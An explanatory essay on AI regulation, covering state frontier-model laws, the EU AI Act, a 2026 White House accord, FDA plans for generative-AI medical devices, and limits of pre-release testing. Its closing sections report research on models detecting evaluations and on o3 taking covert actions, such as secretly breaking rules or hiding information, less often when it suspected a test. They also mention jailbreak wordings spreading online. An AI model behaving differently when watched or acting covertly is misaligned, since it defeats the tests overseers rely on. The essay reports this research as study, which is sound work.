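The threshold works reasonably well for deciding who must run tests. If it covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, and the threshold's ease of use doesn't make up for it. North Dakota's labelling rule for medicines was also easy to apply, but it missed any poison that was not on its list.

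SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still uses the 10²⁶-operation threshold he had objected to. It dropped the vetoed bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. *AISN 63*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety, calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" and traces it to a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. That group recommended starting with transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

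### Europe's two methods

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some systems by their use and some models by their capabilities. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws because all of them make developers assess and disclose risks. But the European Act also covers many risks that are not catastrophic.

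A system is "high-risk" if, for example, an employer uses it to sort job applicants, a bank uses it to assess borrowers, or a manufacturer builds it into certain medical devices as a safety component. The classification depends on how the system is used, much as the regulation of medicines depends on intended use, so the same model may be part of a high-risk system at a bank and face far lighter rules when a customer uses it to draft letters. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and for most of the listed uses the provider makes that judgement without an outside assessor. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August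 2028 at the latest.

The Act's other method applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. This threshold is less rigid than the American one, because a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it after considering factors such as its abilities and number of users.

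The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer if it refuses. The three state laws give officials no comparable power. But the Act does not define how much systemic risk is unacceptable, and the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 has developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

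### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises, first through the voluntary review in the president's June order and then through an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

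The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

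These auditors must assess whether a company's controls work, which matters more than whether it followed its written procedure, as the Illinois auditors check. They should also start a year earlier. But companies will hire them a month before the internal minimum standards are due, so an auditor could end up measuring a company against standards it chose after hiring the auditor.

In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it would probably gain from formal accreditation, but the question is fair. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that their clients did not write, and AI auditors do not yet have equivalent rules.

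### Outside evaluators

Auditors check a developer's procedures, while evaluators test a model or its safeguards directly. The California, New York and Illinois laws all require a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. Only Illinois requires an outside auditor, and none of the three requires an outside evaluator. A developer could probably comply by reporting that no outsider had tested its model.

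The laws at least allow outside testing before release. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish its report on the model first.

Unlike the Illinois auditor, an evaluator invited by a developer has no right to see documents. It also has no guarantee that the developer will publish its findings. Access and publication both depend on what the company agrees to, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful in its criticism.

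### Full compliance with an unknown danger

Suppose a developer with revenues of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its framework lists biological weapons as a catastrophic risk and classifies a model as dangerous if it correctly answers at least 80 percent of 150 exam questions about growing viruses. The model scores 61 percent. The developer publishes the result and the model's intended uses, registers in New York and Illinois, and releases the model. The Illinois auditor later confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and reviewed it before the release.

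The developer has complied with all three state laws, and nobody has lied. But the exam may not measure the kind of help an amateur most needs, such as working out from a photograph why a culture died. The testers may also have failed to draw out the model's full ability. The developer also chose the threshold, and the same model would have counted as dangerous if it had chosen 60 percent.

The model could be harmless, and the published documents would not prove otherwise. After 1962 the FDA could reject a drug application because its supporting study was inadequate, but no official in these states can reject the exam. An attorney general might argue that the developer's claims were unreasonable, but this would be hard to show unless experts already agreed that such exams were poor evidence. The European Commission could run its own evaluation. A good outside evaluator might notice the exam's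 weakness sooner, if the company had invited one.

### The case for regulating procedure

Legislators had good reasons to write procedures anyway. If California had put the virus exam into law in 2025, developers would have had to keep passing it even after researchers found a better test. A legislature may need years to change a test, while a company can change its own within weeks. Developers could also have trained their models to do well on the exam without making them safer.

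Procedures also produce evidence. Once several developers publish their thresholds and results, outsiders can compare them and ask why one company's limit is much looser than another's. Incident reports may show which kinds of failure occur in practice. Whistleblowers get legal protection for disclosing a serious danger. A large developer must also follow the framework it publishes, because each of the three states can fine it for violations.

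Perversely, that last duty is easiest to meet for the company that promises least. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Companies do withdraw safety promises, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its commitments to pause development. The fines are also unlikely to deter a rich company, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to face it.

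The strongest argument for procedural rules is about timing, and it weakens if nobody uses the accumulated evidence to set a standard. New York's new AI office and the Illinois emergency management agency must publish yearly reports that can recommend changes to their states' AI laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers.

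## The US drug regulator's approach to generative AI in medicine

State laws on frontier models leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. In medicine, the FDA has to make that decision, because it regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software can be a device. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on how it might judge devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

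### When software becomes a medical device

American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. If a seller intends a program for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, the program is a device, even if it runs on an ordinary phone. What the firm must do before selling it depends on the risk. High-risk devices need full approval, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. For a low- or moderate-risk device unlike anything on the market, the firm can ask the FDA to classify it as a new type. If something similar is already on sale, the firm usually has to show only that its product is equivalent.

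In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A company can therefore sell a relaxation app without involving the FDA. If the company claims that the app treats anxiety disorder, the app becomes a device, just as a calcium tablet becomes a drug when its maker claims that it treats osteoporosis.

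Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals. The main condition is that the professional can review the reasons for a recommendation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), whether the software supports or directs the professional's judgement also matters under guidance that the FDA updated in January 2026. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

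A general chatbot can give medical advice without coming under the FDA's medical device rules. Suppose a company offers a chatbot for writing, programming and everyday questions, and never promotes it for health. A sixty-year-old man types that his chest has felt tight since lunch and asks whether he should go to hospital. The chatbot replies that he probably has indigestion and suggests an antacid. If another company sold the same model as a "chest pain checker", the risk to the man would be the same, but the product would be a medical device and the company would probably need the FDA's permission to sell it.

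The FDA can look beyond the label, for example at advertising, for evidence of what a seller intends. The first company would be in a weaker position if it encouraged people to ask its chatbot about their health. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency accepted in the discussion paper that some or all current health uses of generative AI may fall outside its oversight, but did not explain which features would make a tool a device.

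There are almost no regulated generative AI products to learn from. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies through FDA review, lists one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it, which may explain the disagreement.

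### The August 2026 discussion paper

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks 26 questions and does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. The paper is not policy, or even draft guidance, and formal rules may be years away. Covington notes that after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took years to issue its main guidance.

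#### Rating the risk

The FDA sketches a grid for rating the risk of each of a device's functions. One axis is how independently the software acts, which ranges from only giving information, such as a heart disease risk score, to directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how badly a wrong answer could hurt somebody who relies on it.

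Innolitics gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, although the software only gives advice in both cases. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

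Sellers could not lower a rating through careful wording. Advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if the software never uses "should" or "recommend", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" does not change that. This is stricter than the law on supplements, where softer wording and a disclaimer keep a product from being regulated as a drug. But the grid applies only to devices, and a seller's wording may still decide whether a product is a device.

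The same answer could also rank higher if it goes to a patient, who may miss a mistake that a specialist would catch. Testers would follow whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions. They would also count unnecessary alarm as an error, so a device could not pass by telling every user to go to hospital. The FDA does not specify how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid.

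#### Testing before sale

A firm would have to test the finished product, including its instructions, filters and user interface, because these can change how the underlying model behaves. Patients can phrase questions in too many ways for anyone to test them all. The FDA is therefore considering benchmarks (reusable sets of test questions and tasks) in three areas, plus a fourth for software that carries out tasks by itself.

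| Area | What testers would examine | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient who needs urgent care |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, follow-up questions, calculations, clear explanations | Ignoring weak kidneys when working out a dose |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers across repeated runs, wordings, accents and groups of patients | Changing the advice when the user rephrases the question |
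| Independent action | Planning, noticing faulty tools, stopping for human approval | Taking an irreversible step without asking anyone |

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic, so the firm would also need what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. It could run the device on past patients' records, or alongside real care with its answers hidden from the staff. It could also use trained actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows new patients as they use the device. The FDA would not always require a prospective study, whereas a new drug needs adequate and well-controlled studies in patients.

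The FDA has not decided what a device should have to match. It suggests a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". If a doctor will use the device, it may be right to test the doctor and the software together. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with what patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The choice of comparison could matter more than the tests themselves, since a mediocre device may look good compared with no care but bad compared with a specialist.

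#### Monitoring and confidential files

Once a device is on sale, the firm might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians might review samples of real conversations, and the firm might watch for a gradual decline in performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the firm monitored the device closely afterwards.

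Many firms will build devices on another company's model. They may know little about how it was trained, and its owner can update it without asking them. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file with information such as where the training data came from, the model's known failures in health care, and a promise to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product worked.

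The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The American Medical Association's Council demanded formulas from makers of remedies in order to publish them, so outsiders could test the products too. Information filed confidentially with the FDA would help its reviewers but not independent researchers.

### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and says the idea comes, at a high level, from how medicine evaluates clinicians. Medical schools cannot test a student on every patient she may meet, so they teach her, examine her and let her practise under supervision. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency cites recent studies in which researchers propose regulating generative AI in much the same way, with exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation.

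The history of medical licensing shows how much such a system can achieve. Many American states repealed their early licensing laws before 1850, and states began licensing doctors again in the 1870s. But a licence meant little if the doctor's medical school was bad. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a report for the Carnegie Foundation on the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. He found that many were businesses that admitted almost anyone who could pay, with poor laboratories and few patients for students to examine. He wanted to keep only 31 of the schools and to base teaching on laboratory science and hospital work.

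The number of American medical schools fell from about 160 in 1904 to 85 in 1920. The decline had started before Flexner's report, which probably sped it up. The decline also did harm, because five of the seven schools for Black doctors closed.

Patients could now assume that a newly licensed doctor had studied the basic sciences, examined real patients and passed an exam, but not that the doctor's treatments worked. The physicians who prescribed Panalba in the 1960s had trained long after Flexner's reforms, but they could not tell from their training that one of the drug's two antibiotics added nothing. Licensing boards also seldom re-examined doctors later in their careers. The FDA's idea of repeating the tests would improve on that practice.

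Passing an exam is also better evidence of competence in a person than in software. A graduate who can list a drug's side effects has usually spent years around patients, and examiners can take much of her common sense for granted. Software may pass the same exam without that experience or common sense. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), an early version of ChatGPT passed the American licensing exam in 2023, but doctors are still not at risk of losing their jobs. The FDA's benchmarks would partly address this problem by testing things that nobody thinks to test in a human, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

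### The NOHARM study

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) have already built a benchmark, described in *First, do NOHARM*, for one of these abilities: giving safe advice on a patient's care. They started with real written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties, changed details to hide the patients' identities, and added ten variants of each case that should not change the right answer.

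For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, 4,249 in all. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A high score meant that omitting the action could harm the patient, and a low score meant that doing it could. The researchers called an error severe only if all three raters did. An AI grader then checked which actions each system had recommended.

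In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an immunotherapy infusion. Her next dose was two weeks away, and she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her cancer doctor and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to prevent a reaction.

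The main results cover 20 general and medical language models and four tools that search the medical literature before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. The four search tools made the fewest such errors. All the systems did worse on the variants, although the added details were irrelevant.

The study also included an imaginary doctor who did nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Every AI system had a lower rate. This is a good argument for using one where the alternative is no care, but a much weaker argument where a patient could see a specialist.

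More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. The condition Congress set for software that advises doctors offers little protection against these omissions. A doctor can review the software's reasons for recommending a drug, but has nothing to review if it never mentions the test.

These percentages are based on the opinions of physicians, mostly specialists at academic hospitals. They are not rates of injury, because nobody followed the advice. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the system had only implied it. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the results provide little evidence about the man with chest pain. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5 to 13 percent of chatbot answers to patients' questions unsafe.

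Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They did better when they could use AI, but still worse than leading models alone. The physicians who used the assistant sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their own and the assistant's. A regulator who tested only the software would miss this, since patients would get the plan the doctor wrote.

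The study also provides evidence on whether AI can grade AI, which the FDA would allow if the grader were independent of both the firm and the model developer. The grader in NOHARM agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. *No-Harm-Jury*, however, cites research in which there was almost no agreement between different AI judges' scores. The NOHARM grader probably did better because it had the narrower task of checking answers against a list that physicians had already rated.

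### What doctors and companies told the FDA

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supported the two-axis grid but asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It agreed that "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, but said firms also need to know what would make it less directive. Without clear criteria, two firms could rate similar devices differently. The Chamber also warned that if requirements jump at a line on the grid, firms will design their products to fall just below it. Supplement makers do this when they word their claims, so the warning is reasonable.

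The Chamber objected to the word "competency" because it suggests that a system has general, human-like ability. It would rather have the FDA test whether a device performs particular tasks and identify where it fails. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since the FDA already proposes to choose tests based on a device's intended use. But the name could mislead patients into thinking that a device that passed a "competency" test is equal to a licensed doctor.

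The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Hardly anyone disputes that aim, and the grid is one attempt at it, but it is harder to settle who is responsible for mistakes. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how well these devices work, because they say the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors gain from that arrangement, but they are right that a busy clinician cannot test a model. It would be harder to blame the developer when a doctor ignores good advice, as many did in the NOHARM study.

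Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that does a doctor's job. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, and software that diagnoses and prescribes could fall under both state and FDA authority.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for checks that device makers already perform. She thinks the FDA skipped the earlier step of explaining how a firm should specify what a device whose answers vary so much is supposed to do. Without that specification, a firm has no sound basis for choosing a pass mark.

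### Reaching patients before authorisation

The paper's most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for monitoring it afterwards. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, says that a study before sale tests one version of a model at one moment and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues after the model changes. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices on paper but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

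The FDA is running a pilot programme in which Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind may offer digital health products to patients without the usual authorisation, but must send the agency data on how the products perform, according to *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) on the health technology blog Yesil Science. Critics object that the companies largely set their own safety limits, including which patients should not use the products.

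Such data can reveal obvious mistakes, like a dangerous dose or a missed emergency, but they are much weaker evidence that a product helps. Many people with depression improve within months whatever they do, so an app with no effect could still have encouraging results. To rule that out, the companies would also need results from similar patients who did not use the app.

The FDA would then have to act on bad results. It took about seven years to act on ephedra, partly because it had to prove that the product was dangerous. It should be able to move faster in the pilot, since these companies are selling by its permission and hold no authorisation that it would have to withdraw.

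## Whether drug-style approval would work for AI

While the FDA tries letting patients use some medical AI before authorisation, others want the most capable AI models to go through its older, stricter process of testing and approval before release. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for such a system in October 2026. The newest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* of 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed these systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

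### The case for approval

Emilia Javorsky is a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that frontier AI is "in its own Clark Stanley era", because companies release powerful systems on vague promises and without independent oversight. She wants developers to have to prove that their systems are safe. The regulator would have full access to the model and could audit the company, and developers would report problems after release, as drug companies report side effects.

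Her main argument is that when nobody has to test, a company that spends months on safety falls behind rivals that don't, and a rule that binds all of them removes this disadvantage. She overstates what drug law requires when she says a new drug must be at least as good as existing treatments, since a firm can often win approval by showing that its drug works better than a placebo. But her argument about competition doesn't depend on that claim. She also notes that a regulator can recall a drug but may have no way to recall software. The FDA recovered nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, but nobody could recover every copy of a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

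Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, are more interested in what the regulator can learn. They told Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*, that developers know far more about their models than officials do, and that officials can demand this information when deciding whether to approve a model. They contrasted this with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had been promised early access to models but had to find the dangers itself. Under approval, the developer would have to show that its model had no dangers serious enough to justify refusing it. They also liked that the FDA examines riskier and newer products more closely.

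The most detailed plan is *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows mainly from how American officials certify new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would need permission before training, and would have to give the regulator a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and evidence of its security. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the developer could deploy it.

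Drug law has no real equivalent of the plan's requirement for permission before training. The plan includes this requirement because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the developer could use it internally, before any release review began.

*Certified Safe* supports the aircraft model by citing American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the plan's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. But engineers understand why aeroplanes fail, and they learned much of this by studying crashes. The plan lists two unsolved problems that aircraft inspectors no longer have to the same degree: writing a complete list of requirements, and designing experiments that reliably test them.

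### Six conditions for approval

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identified six conditions an industry must meet before approval can work. They found that the conditions hold fairly well for medicines. They doubted that AI met them yet, though they did not rule out that it could.

Drug-style approval depends on having an identifiable product, and AI does not meet this condition today. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of people who took it. An AI model changes as its developer adjusts the filters and customers retrain it on their own data or connect it to tools that let it act. Any of these changes can alter the risk, so it is unclear when a model has become a new product that needs a new approval. For medical devices, the FDA partly addresses this problem by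 letting a firm state in advance what it will change and how it will test the changes. That would work for planned updates to AI models, but hardly for changes customers make.

**Identifiable firms.** The companies that train frontier AI models are easy to identify. Few can afford to do it, they are well known in the field, and New York and Illinois will start registering the large ones in January. The exceptions are companies that modify a model somebody else has released, which may be small and numerous. Javorsky considers the difficulty of regulating openly released models something of a distraction, because only a handful of companies can build the largest ones. She is right about how few can build them, but removing a model's safeguards costs far less than training it.

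**Measurable risks.** Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and reviewers have measurements and statistics for the damage. People can name some of the dangers of AI but can't give them a probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Developers look for dangers by "red teaming", in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but testers tend to try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial institutions' stress tests, which before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests of AI have multiplied since they wrote, but nobody can convert a score on an exam about viruses into the chance of an epidemic, so AI fails this condition too.

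**Visible testing.** A drug company registers its trials, runs them in hospitals and involves outside doctors and statisticians, so the FDA knows that a trial is happening and can ask what became of it. AI developers run most tests on their own computers. State laws now require large developers to publish summaries of their tests, and starting in 2028 auditors in Illinois will see internal documents, so AI partly meets this condition. Medicine doesn't fully meet it either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years their makers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. A legislature could make AI testing more visible by requiring access and paying inspectors. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners but have no comparable workforce for AI.

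Drug-style approval depends on development being visible. It is hard to sell a new medicine widely in secret, because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must pay for it. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and does little harm, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model inside the company for months. Training a model takes so much computing power that the data centre's owner would probably notice, but that helps less if the developer is the owner. AI development is therefore visible, at best, during large training runs, and much less so afterwards.

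Frontier AI has only a few firms, which makes it easier to supervise than an industry with thousands. But the FDA also depends on people it does not employ. A doctor can decline to prescribe an approved drug that she thinks is useless, and an insurer can decline to pay for it. Few professions in AI have a comparable duty to the person affected.

AI clearly meets one of the six conditions and partly meets three. It fails the other two, which concern what the regulator is judging and how much harm the AI might do. Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles were perhaps the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing the rules.

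Carpenter and Ezell's best reason for optimism is that medicine did not meet the conditions at first either. The 1906 Act gave officials no power to refuse a drug, and the methods for testing drugs developed alongside the laws that required the tests. An approval law for AI might likewise give companies a reason to invent better tests. But medicine also learned from disasters, and they concede that this is a bad way to learn if the first disaster could be hard to recover from.

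### Whether the product works

These proposals focus on danger, but since 1962 the FDA has also required proof that a drug does what its maker claims. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that AI policy has neglected the need for such proof. Nobody can judge whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms without evidence of the benefits, which AI companies mostly assert rather than demonstrate.

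Drug-style approval is hard to apply to general-purpose AI systems, partly because their makers rarely claim anything specific enough to test. A regulator can measure how well software sold for spotting broken bones on X-rays does that job, but selling a product as a helpful assistant doesn't specify what to measure. The AI Now Institute therefore concludes that approval suits finished applications better than the underlying models, whose possible harms may be impossible to list fully in advance. For the underlying models, the institute would at least require documentation, including of the training data, so that whoever evaluates an application knows what it is built on.

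The argument for drug-style approval is strongest when the people who buy a system are not the people it affects. Employers, police forces and welfare offices use AI on job applicants, suspects and claimants, who cannot choose a different system and may not know that one is being used. The argument is weaker for a coding assistant, because the programmer who pays for it can judge it herself. Evidence of benefit is also less useful against catastrophic risk. Even with perfect proof that a model makes programmers faster, a regulator would still have to decide how much danger to a hospital's network to accept in exchange for that speed.

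### Why rare harm is hard to rule out

Testing for benefit also has a statistical advantage. Suppose a new painkiller relieves headaches in 60 percent of patients and a dummy pill does so in 40 percent. With 100 patients in each group, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 200 trials. A study this small is enough because every patient adds to the result, whether or not they improve.

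Now suppose the painkiller also kills one patient in 10,000. There is a 99 percent chance that all 100 patients who took it survive, so the study that showed the drug works provides almost no evidence about the deaths. Approval of frontier AI would largely involve questions about rare and severe harm like this, because that is what people fear most from these models.

Statisticians have a simple formula, the "rule of three", for how much a clean record proves. Let *p* be the chance that a model fails on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

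(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Therefore *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* tests would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time. In that sense, a tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

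| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

If a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the system could still plausibly fail 100,000 times in 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. To bring the plausible total down to one failure, the developer would need three times as many failure-free trials as there will be uses.

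Drugs have the same problem. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them dies of it, the drug might still kill one patient in 1,000. The FDA can accept this risk partly because it weighs it against a benefit that the firm has proved. Deaths after approval also tend to happen one patient at a time, so doctors may notice a pattern before the total is very large. And there are often early signs of harm. For example, a drug that occasionally destroys a patient's liver may cause mild changes in many other patients' blood tests. AI has no well-established sign of that kind, and if the feared harm is a biological attack, a regulator cannot wait for several attacks before acting.

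### What the calculation leaves out

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of how people will later use the model. That is usually false.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary talking toy. A regulator tests whether the toy refuses dangerous requests, but every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", and no safe one does. The toy could pass by refusing any request that contains that word, and it would then answer a child who asked for bomb instructions without saying "help". The paper argues that drug trials and crash tests avoid this problem because scientists can generalise from a theory of cause and effect. For example, a car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour will also protect them at 30. Nobody has such a theory for large AI models.

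Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that a set of test questions, however large, cannot show how a model will behave later. That conclusion goes too far for ordinary use. If the toy's maker drew a random sample of what children really say to it, the rule of three would apply whatever shortcut the toy had learned, just as a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. The conclusion is much better supported when users are looking for the model's weaknesses.

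If one wording in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, a random sample of 3,000 requests will almost certainly miss it. But attackers try variations on whatever nearly worked, and once one of them posts the successful wording online, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate then jumps, although the model has not changed. A drug's failure rate can also rise after approval, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but patients do not search for ways to make a drug poison them. Amazon's researchers found a gap in Claude Fable 5 within days, despite its long testing before release.

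The model may also change after the test. Three thousand clean trials are evidence about the version tested, with the filters and tools it had at the time. If the developer then gives the model access to a customer's email, there are in effect no trials yet of anything it could do with that access.

#### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can do this. Models were asked to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. Models were better at recognising tests when they had to carry out a task with tools than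 in ordinary chats. This is a concern because an AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot.

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere found that it can. They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of a test, and more when they made it less aware.

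The training may well have made o3 more honest. But some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests, so 0.4 percent is probably too low an estimate for real use. More trials of the same kind would not correct the estimate, because the rule of three would only give a narrower bound on how the model behaves when it detects a test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

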